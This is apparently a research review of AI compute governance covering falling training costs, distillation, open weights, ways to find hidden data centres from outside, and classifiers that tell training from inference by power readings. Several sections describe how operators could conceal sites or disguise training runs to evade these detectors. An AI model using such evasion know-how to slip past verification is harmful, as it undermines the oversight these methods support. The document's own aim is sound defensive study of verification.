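MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in a training run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and the gap kept widening. Improvements that help equally at every size added up to less than 10× and made up under a tenth of the total gain.

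The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, which an RTX 5090 could do in about three hours, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. Their result might not hold at that scale. It also might not hold in the future, because researchers have had little reason to focus on small runs while computing power kept growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on compute could lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

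### How long until a capability is ten times cheaper

If hardware improves by a factor h each year and algorithms by a factor a, the cost of training to a fixed capability falls by h × a, and the time for it to fall tenfold is

years = log(10) / log(h × a)

With hardware at 1.4× a year, the estimates above give:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Time until ten times cheaper | Time until one gaming card could match a 10^25 FLOP run in a year |
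|---|---|---|
| None (1×) | 6.8 years | 24 years |
| Low (3×) | 19 months | 5.7 years |
| Middle (6×) | 13 months | 3.9 years |
| High (60×) | 6 months | 1.9 years |

The last column assumes that gaming cards at the same price also get 1.4 times faster each year, that memory does not limit training, and that small runs benefit as much as large ones. The last two assumptions are generous. Changing the hardware rate to 1.3 or 1.5 times makes little difference except in the top row.

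Documented costs have fallen at rates closest to the low row's 4.2× a year. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8× a year with hardware included. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2× a year. Both cases predate most recent work on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so progress may have sped up since.

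GPT-3 also provides a longer test of the higher rates. Training it took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If the requirement had fallen 3× a year for six years, an RTX 5090 could now train a model as good as GPT-3 in about two months. At 6× a year, it would take 22 hours. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, 22 hours of compute is enough to train a model with roughly 240 million parameters, which seems very unlikely to match GPT-3, with its 175 billion. At 60× a year, training would take a tenth of a second.

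So the high rate can't have held for long, and the middle one looks too fast over six years. Scher's figures may still be right for the months after a leading model appears, when other developers copy its methods and train on its outputs. Over longer periods, the low row is a better guide, though even it may overstate how fast costs fall on a small machine.

Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, argues in *The Closing Window* that compute governance would likely become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments that want to keep the option of restraining AI development would therefore, Barnett argues, probably have to restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. Restricting research would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and Barnett concedes that it may be hard to enforce. A fixed FLOP threshold would also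 cover a shrinking share of dangerous training runs over time.

### Distillation and open weights

Most people with a gaming card have no need to wait for cheaper training, because they can download a model that somebody else trained.

Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one RTX 5090 graphics card with the best models of any size, and found that the small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One of its measures is GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 answered 75% of them correctly in December 2024. By July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on the card, had reached 74%.

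The real lag is probably longer, because Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models* gives some idea of the effect, though it covers open models of all sizes. They were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers can't optimise for. Epoch's data also end in August 2025. In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 one RTX 5090 would run a model equal to GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models at the time.

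Many small models get their strength from distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". The teacher's answers are better training data than raw internet text, so the student learns faster. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch's newsletter. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a 33-billion-parameter student of its R1 model that scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 60% that OpenAI's o1-mini had scored four months earlier.

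The 3% figure leaves out the teacher's own training. Someone still has to carry out that large run, and a monitor might detect it. Distillation spreads existing abilities, and on its own it doesn't take a student beyond its teacher. But it weakens the link between a model's training compute and what it can do. Ansari describes how a developer could train a teacher above a legal threshold, keep it private and sell a student trained below the threshold.

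Open weights are a more direct shortcut, because anyone can copy a model's published parameters and skip pre-training. Pilz and colleagues point out that publication is irreversible. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at around a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk but not in a gaming card's memory. The largest open models therefore still need a small cluster, while smaller ones can run on home computers.

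A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so Barnett argues that training is much easier to restrict than use. Monitoring compute does little to control a model that people already have. If the model turned out to be dangerous, a government would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, and could never confirm that all the copies were gone.

### Who gains from cheaper training

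It would be easy to conclude that small developers are about to catch up with large ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why that doesn't follow. In their model,

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts money into compute and f_a converts compute into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two results. The *access effect* is that a given performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, and this applies to the largest budgets too. By the time a small developer can afford what the leader had two years ago, the leader has moved on.

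Pilz and colleagues infer that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest developers, whom governments can most easily observe. Governments and companies would then have some time to prepare defences before the same abilities became widely available. For example, a leading model might find and help repair software flaws before weaker models could exploit them.

Later data broadly support both effects. The lag of 6 to 12 months on consumer cards reflects the access effect, at least for running models. As for the other effect, Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the lag amounts to 7 to 14 points, compared with about 6 points between OpenAI's o1-mini and its full o1 model.

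The leaders are also spending much more, which Pilz and colleagues expected to widen the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, and no hobbyist's budget is growing that fast. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that large runs benefit most from new methods, the leaders also get more from each dollar.

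It is less clear whether the gap will last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets eventually catch up if the field shares at least some of its progress, though companies that keep their best methods secret could delay this considerably. Pilz and colleagues add that performance on some tasks reaches a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives a noticeable advantage there.

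A lead is also less comforting where a fixed level of ability is enough to do harm. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a better model exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues say that attack may be much easier than defence in biotechnology, so even a superior model might not protect anyone. For such abilities, the time between their appearance in a leading model and their arrival on ordinary computers matters most. On Epoch's figures, that could be less than a year if developers publish the weights of their models or of models distilled from them. If they publish neither, it depends on how soon someone else can afford the training run.

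## Finding an air-gapped data centre from outside

Unlike a gaming card running in someone's home, a hall with 10,000 AI chips can be detected from outside even if it isn't connected to the internet, because it uses as much electricity as about 10,000 American homes and turns all of it into heat.

Chips in an air-gapped data centre can't send activity logs to a verifier or answer online checks of their location and permission to run. A monitor also loses internet traffic as evidence, but this matters less because a training run in a single building produces very little of it.

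An air-gapped data centre still leaves physical evidence, because somebody has to build the hall, deliver the chips, supply power day and night, remove the heat and hire staff. A rival state can observe some of this without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for these ways of observing, and separates them from methods that need the suspected state's approval or depend on rules about hardware.

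The methods differ in how small a site they can find and in what they confuse with AI:

| Method | What it measures | Smallest site it finds | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite images | Buildings, cooling plant, generators, substations | About 10 MW, on limited evidence | Warehouses, factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| Thermal images | Heat from roofs and cooling plant | No separate estimate | Cryptocurrency mines, hot industrial plant |
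| Grid and fuel records | High, steady consumption | About 10 MW | Smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals |
| Geophysical sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Depends on getting a sensor close | Other heavy machinery |
| Open sources | Permits, company statements, news | No fixed size, but coverage thins below 100 MW | Ordinary data centres, projects that never get built |
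| Informants and whistleblowers | What staff and suppliers know | No physical minimum | Mistaken or invented reports |

### What 10 megawatts can do

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, at one kilowatt each. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 292 days.

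One kilowatt per chip is a little low. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW once servers and network switches are included. At that rate of 1.5 kW per chip, 10 MW runs only 6,700 chips, which take 44 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

All these times shrink as chips do more work per watt. Suppose that efficiency improves 1.4× a year, the same rate as computing power per dollar:

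| Years from now | H100-equivalents on 10 MW | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Power needed for 10^25 FLOP in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 10 MW |
| 1 | 14,000 | 21 days | 209 days | 7.1 MW |
| 3 | 27,000 | 11 days | 107 days | 3.6 MW |
| 5 | 54,000 | 5 days | 54 days | 1.9 MW |

After five years, a site that stays at 10 MW could pass the American threshold in under two months, and a 2 MW site, which satellites may well miss, could pass the European one in a month.

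Progress could be faster than that. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. That would raise the number per megawatt from 840 to 2,290 in two years, or 1.65× a year. Five years at that rate would put over 120,000 H100-equivalents on 10 MW. But the rate may not hold elsewhere, because this is one site moving from old chips to new ones, and Epoch counts H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic.

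A hidden site might not keep pace with improvements in chip efficiency, because an operator who set chips aside before an agreement took effect and can't buy more has to keep using those chips.

### Satellite images and Epoch AI's catalogue

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centres, which is probably the best open test of what an outsider can learn about them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff find a site, study it and estimate what it holds.

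The leads come mostly from company announcements, news, social media and older databases. For example, staff read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings, and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

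From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch relies on three features in combination: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units also give an estimate of size, because the number and width of the fans indicate how much heat they can remove:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

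IT power is the power the computers draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives the number of chips.

Epoch staff counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. Staff once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

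Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch has identified sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) also gives 15%, but for 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its catalogue had grown to cover 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

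The other half isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, has concentrated on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Its success shows how much a small team can discover about companies that announce their projects and apply for permits, but an operator who does neither would be much harder to find.

Images are also good for catching false statements about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aircraft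 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, although the company had been offered permits for only 15.

The Federation of American Scientists judges optical images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and best used to follow construction at known sites. Its study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit in existing buildings and lack the usual features. The study's author also worked on Epoch's catalogue, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

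Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. But they need access to the airspace, which a state hiding a data centre can refuse.

### Where the 10-megawatt limit comes from

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW and might fail below that. The claim rests on one source, a program for recognising data centres that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. By their account, it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and none of the smaller ones. The sample had only four smaller sites, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, including a small university cluster.

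That is weak evidence for a limit at 10 MW, because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW and the program might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses also don't prove that the program can't recognise small sites, since a program that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites above 10 MW the program recognised, or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. Without a false-alarm rate, the perfect score is hard to interpret, because a program that flagged every large building with cooling equipment might get it too. They acknowledge that their number rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities.

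Cooling equipment provides the better argument for a limit near 10 MW. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual.

A 1 MW site typically uses air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, instead of cooling towers. A 100 kW cluster fits in a 12-metre container, with air conditioning of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. A satellite could photograph the container, but nobody would have reason to examine it further.

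Some data centres above the 10 MW limit can also be hard to identify from outside. Epoch notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

Roughly 10 MW seems a fair estimate of the size at which a data centre begins to look unusual to someone examining the right building. Finding that building is harder, even when nobody is hiding it, and Epoch warns that many sites below 100 MW may be missing from its catalogue. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a monitor could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

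A government might want a much bigger secret project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much computing power China could divert before an agreement with the United States. A reader commenting on *Plan A*, the group's list of questions for further research, quotes its median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any detection. At one kilowatt each, these would need 1,500 MW, and a single site that size would rival the largest in Epoch's catalogue. However, chips will need less power by then, and a project could occupy many sites. The group reports "substantial uncertainty" about its covert-project estimates.

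### Heat, electricity and vibration

A thermal image can show whether a data centre is running, which an ordinary photograph often can't. A 10 MW hall of 2,000 square metres gives off 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre, about five times as strong as full sunlight. But much of that heat leaves in warm air or water vapour, and a thermal image mainly records surface temperatures. Koopmanschap and Barten treat visible and infrared satellite images as one method, so they give no separate minimum size for thermal detection.

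SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images taken from space, published a 3.5-metre resolution image of cooling systems and substations operating at a site in Rockdale, Texas. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. Bitcoin mines are also full of hot chips, so even a good thermal image of an active site does not show that it is used for AI.

A data centre's electricity records also resemble those of many other sites. Its load is high and nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. A utility will notice a customer that draws 10 MW around the clock, but it has other customers like that. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, with 70% confidence, and thought this was probably an undercount. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined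 capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also run day and night.

Some large electricity users are easy to tell apart from data centres. A smelter has furnaces and ore deliveries, and some bitcoin miners switch off when electricity is expensive, which would delay a training run. There are too many smaller sites to examine each one this closely. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kW, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 100 kW load would not stand out among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

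Grid records require the utility's cooperation and don't cover a site that generates its own power, but on-site generation leaves other traces. A 10 MW site uses about 7 million kilowatt-hours in 29 days. A diesel generator gets roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre, so the site would burn 1.75 million litres over that period, or about two tanker loads a day. Gas turbines need a pipeline instead of tankers, and their exhaust stacks are visible from above, as xAI's were in Memphis.

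Geophysical sensors pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions from the machines, and vibration from compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, because someone has to place a sensor near the site. They don't estimate how small a facility the sensors could detect. Other machinery vibrates too, so a reading is strongest as evidence where there should be no machinery, such as beneath an apparently empty hillside.

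### Permits, suppliers and people

A large building can be traced through documents such as permits. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, which can reveal the number of generators and their capacity, and sometimes includes blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch checks such documents against satellite images and company statements. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

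Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' records could expose an undeclared site. *aml for ai as a verification mechanism*, posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes tracking key points in AI infrastructure to flag preparations for a large training run. But permits are unavailable in much of the world, and a state hiding a data centre would be unlikely to publish them.

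People may be the best source when documents don't reveal a site. An engineer may report the project, or a supplier may remember an unusual order. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, with strong precedents. One nuclear precedent is from 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

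How much protection this gives depends on how many people know the secret. If each of n people has a probability p of reporting it within a year, and they decide independently, then

probability of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each person who knows about a secret data centre has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it within a year. If 20 people know, the chance of at least one report in that year is 2%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 2,000, counting builders and suppliers, it is 86%. The real probability per person is unknown and would vary a lot between countries. People also wouldn't decide independently, because a state would choose them for loyalty and could punish their families. Still, the calculation shows that small sites, which are harder to spot by satellite, are also safer from informants because they need fewer staff.

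Human reports can also be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on an informant, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted he had made them up. A builder might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret one. A tip is most useful when it gives a location that someone can check.

### Underground and underwater sites

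Putting a data centre underground hides most of what satellite images would show, but the space still has to be prepared. Building a 2,000-square-metre hall with a six-metre ceiling means digging out 12,000 cubic metres of rock, or 1,200 lorry loads of ten cubic metres each, and the access tunnels would add more. Using an existing mine would require less digging. Either way, the site needs a power supply and has to get rid of 10 MW of heat through ventilation shafts or in water.

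Iran built another enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. The American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009, before it began operating. This is encouraging for verifiers, but such examples are biased because they include only the sites that were found.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Cold water makes cooling easy, and submarine cables can carry enough power. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, but the largest fully submerged experiment they describe in detail, Microsoft's Project Natick, ran 864 servers on 240 kilowatts off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020.

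Maintenance is the biggest obstacle to running a large AI cluster underwater. Fewer than 1% of the servers in Natick, Microsoft's underwater data centre, failed in two years, but large AI clusters also depend on thousands of optical connections that people have to clean, reseat and replace by hand. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about one every half hour. A wealthy state could install a great deal of spare equipment, but this would be expensive and take a long time.

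Once such a cluster was running, it would be hard to find. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of the surrounding water with

temperature rise = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × mixing depth)

In a nearly still lake, 150 MW of heat released across 300 metres would warm a 35-metre column of water by about 0.7°C. In summer, when only the top ten metres mix, the warming would be about 2.4°C. A thermal image could show this warming. In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat until the change was smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C.

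Sound helps a little more. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the country's electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues think that a sensor 5 to 20 kilometres away could detect the cluster. A state's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometres from its coast, so the sensor would usually have to be inside them. It would also pick up ships, wind farms and pumping stations, which hum at the same frequencies. A small underwater vehicle with sonar could confirm what was there, but an alert navy would probably notice it.

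An undersea cluster is most likely to be detected during construction. Its pressure-resistant hulls require the same skills as full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transponder. This check would miss a cable laid before monitoring began or one that looked like ordinary commercial work, but repairs would keep bringing ships back to the same area.

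Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are less likely to be used to evade a treaty than underground halls or ordinary-looking industrial buildings. Both alternatives allow repairs and don't need a small, conspicuous fleet. They may be easier to find once running, but their construction attracts less attention. A verifier with limited resources would probably do better to study unusual industrial buildings than to search the seabed.

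### Combining weak signs

Since each method confuses AI with something else, a verifier has to combine them. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a sign should change one's mind:

likelihood ratio = share of hidden AI sites that show the sign / share of other buildings that show it

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a country has one hidden 10 MW site and 100,000 other buildings that might conceivably be it. The 3% in the table below is the share of smaller American commercial buildings with a cooling tower. The other percentages are made up for illustration.

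| Sign | Hidden AI sites that show it | Other buildings that show it | Likelihood ratio | Odds that a building showing all signs so far is the hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 100,000 |
| Cooling towers on a small building | 90% | 3% | 30 | 1 to 3,300 |
| Steady load day and night | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 to 370 |
| No known business that explains the load | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1 to 37 |
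| A tip from an insider | 5% | 0.05% | 100 | 2.7 to 1 |

A building with the first three signs is still almost certainly innocent. But only about 15 innocent buildings would have all three, few enough for inspectors to visit. An insider's tip about a building with all three signs would raise the probability that it was the hidden site to 73%.

On the same numbers, the hidden site has only a 40% chance of showing all three physical and business signs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5), so the search is more likely than not to miss it. Loosening the criteria would make the site more likely to appear on the list, but would also add many more unrelated buildings to inspect.

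Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent among innocent buildings as well as among hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent channels. They are independent as instruments, since a building misclassified by one may be classified correctly by the other, but the signs they detect can occur together in innocent buildings. A bitcoin mine, for example, can have both heavy cooling and a steady load. Suppose that 60% of innocent buildings with cooling towers also have a steady load, instead of 10%. The second likelihood ratio then falls from 9 to 1.5, about 90 innocent buildings are on the list, and the probability after the tip is 31%.

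Concealment mostly affects what a verifier can conclude from finding no signs of a data centre. If 90% of hidden sites have visible cooling towers, the absence of towers cuts the odds that a building is a hidden site by a factor of about ten. If operators reduce that share to 30%, the absence of towers cuts the odds by little more than a quarter. A satellite image showing no towers then gives little reassurance, though visible towers would still be a reason to investigate.

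A government's behaviour is also evidence. Teague and colleagues argue that a state would attract suspicion if it rejected agreed underwater sensors or surveys. But it might be protecting its submarines, so a refusal is probably only modest evidence of an air-gapped data centre.

Someone ultimately has to look inside a suspected data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend combining satellite images and open sources with inspections of suspect sites, and checking declared data centres for hidden rooms. An inspector could tell a bitcoin mine from an AI cluster fairly easily, because specialised bitcoin-mining chips are useless for training a model.

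## Telling training from other work inside a known data centre

An inspector who has confirmed that a hall is full of AI chips still has to find out whether the chips are training a model or running one. The inspector could tell from the operator's files, but few operators would open their code to a rival government. Several researchers have therefore tried to recognise training from electricity use and other physical readings, which reveal much less about the model. In experiments published in 2026, they recognised undisguised training almost every time. Disguised training was harder to recognise, and one of the best results depends on readings that an operator could fake.

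### Why training has a rhythm

Each training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the chip runs the model on a batch of text to get its predictions. In the backward pass, it works out how every parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimiser update, it changes the parameters. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip draws less power during this part.

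In a large training run, thousands of chips process parts of the batch at the same time, then exchange data to combine their corrections and wait for the slowest chip. Power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Because the chips are synchronised, the power draw of the whole building rises and falls with them.

Inference has a forward pass but no backward pass or weight update. The chip processes each prompt in a short burst of heavy calculation, then generates the answer one token at a time. Requests arrive at random, and at every step the software can add new ones to the batch and remove finished ones. The power draw therefore fluctuates a lot, but without a regular rhythm.

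Training on a passage takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it with a finished model, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove this difference. However, a verifier who doesn't know how many tokens a chip processed can't use the difference directly, because training on one token takes about as much arithmetic as reading three. They also compared 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 by arithmetic per byte of memory traffic, and about 35% fell within the range typical of training. Detectors therefore have to use how readings change over time.

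### Counters inside the chip

NVIDIA's GPUs have built-in counters for quantities such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They classified each 30-second stretch of readings with a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

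New chips appear every year, so a classifier also has to work on hardware that was not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by leaving out each of nine GPU models in turn and testing the classifier on the missing model. Accuracy was above 99% for all nine, though the tests did not include disguised workloads.

They then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier. In each round they devised new disguises, measured how many evaded detection, and added examples to the classifier's training data. After that, it caught those disguises every time. It was less reliable against disguises it had not been trained on, especially in the last round, when the evader had a copy of the previous classifier to study. Detection rates there ranged from 43 to 87%. The 43% was for a light form of fine-tuning mixed with a lot of inference, which is very different from training a large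 model from scratch.

Larger jobs were harder to hide. When disguised training ran across several GPUs in one server, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, partly because the GPUs had to exchange data. This is encouraging for detecting large training runs, but the experiments stopped at eight GPUs, and nobody yet knows how well the method works across thousands of servers.

Rahman and Tajdari also measured one desktop computer's power draw at the wall with a smart plug. With some disguises, the computer drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU's own reading, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific jobs, because the disguises made the rest of the computer work harder. The GPU's counters recorded none of this extra power, so a second sensor outside the chip can expose a disguise that the counters miss.

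### Most alarms would be false

An accuracy of 98.2% sounds high enough to act on, but much depends on how rare undeclared training is. The classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 jobs that operators have declared as something other than training, and that one in a thousand is in fact training:

| Jobs | Flagged as training | Not flagged |
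|---|---|---|
| 100 undeclared training jobs | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 honest jobs | 3,057 | 96,843 |

Only 99 of the 3,156 alarms (about 3%) are real. Inspectors who followed up every alarm would check about 31 legitimate jobs for each violation.

The same classifier would be far more useful at a site already under suspicion. If one in ten jobs there were undeclared training, about 78% of the alarms would be real.

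The rates above are for 30-second stretches, while a real job may last for days. If the mistakes were independent, a verifier could nearly eliminate them by watching for longer. An hour of training would produce about 119 flags in 120 stretches, and an hour of other work about 4. But an inference job that resembles training in one stretch may well resemble it in all the others, so a verifier would need error rates for whole jobs, measured on the kinds of work that real data centres do.

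### A probe on the power cable

An operator who controls a computer's software can make its counters show any value. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took their readings from outside the chip instead. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second.

The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest sorted them into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so a slower probe would have been enough.

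Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four disguises, each of which slowed training. On the four models for which they report the slowdown, a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The exception was again light fine-tuning mixed with inference, which it caught 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the short dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%, although they designed the rule with this disguise in mind.

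The inference recordings cover only prompt reading, not answer generation, so they leave out much of what a commercial service does. Every training recording also contains at least one complete update, but a five-second recording of a slower run might not.

Some evidence suggests that the published classifiers would work less well on other set-ups. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran two of them on new recordings from another set-up with the same type of GPU. The classifier trained on disguised examples caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also flagged every stretch of genuine prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed the hardest hidden run completely. Kimpson's equipment took readings much less often and filtered them differently, so the test was not an exact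 repeat, though a verifier would face similar differences between sites.

### A meter for the whole building

Putting a probe on every GPU requires a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply could detect the once-a-second rhythm. Facility-scale measurements are proprietary, so they used simulated power readings. They based the training part of the simulation on a published model of AI power use and built the inference part themselves.

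The rhythm of a training run drifts, which makes it harder to detect. Chips overheat, network links get congested, and one slow component delays every other chip, so a run that starts at 0.9 steps a second may later do 0.8 or 1.1. A test for a sharp peak at one frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted by about 0.4 steps a second.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving signal. It works like this:

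1. The software cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it measures the strength of 23 possible rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It scores each by how far it stands above the typical strength in that frame, on a logarithmic scale.
3. It then finds the path through the frames, one rhythm per frame, that has the highest score after a penalty for moving:

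path score = (total strength along the path − number of steps moved) / number of frames

Suppose a signal has a strength of 3 in each of three frames and moves up one frequency step between frames, with nothing at the other frequencies. A path that follows the signal scores (3 + 3 + 3 − 2) / 3, or about 2.3, while one that stays at the starting frequency scores (3 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 1. Random fluctuations in inference can produce a strong frequency in one frame, but the next strong one is usually several steps away, so the penalty keeps the score low.

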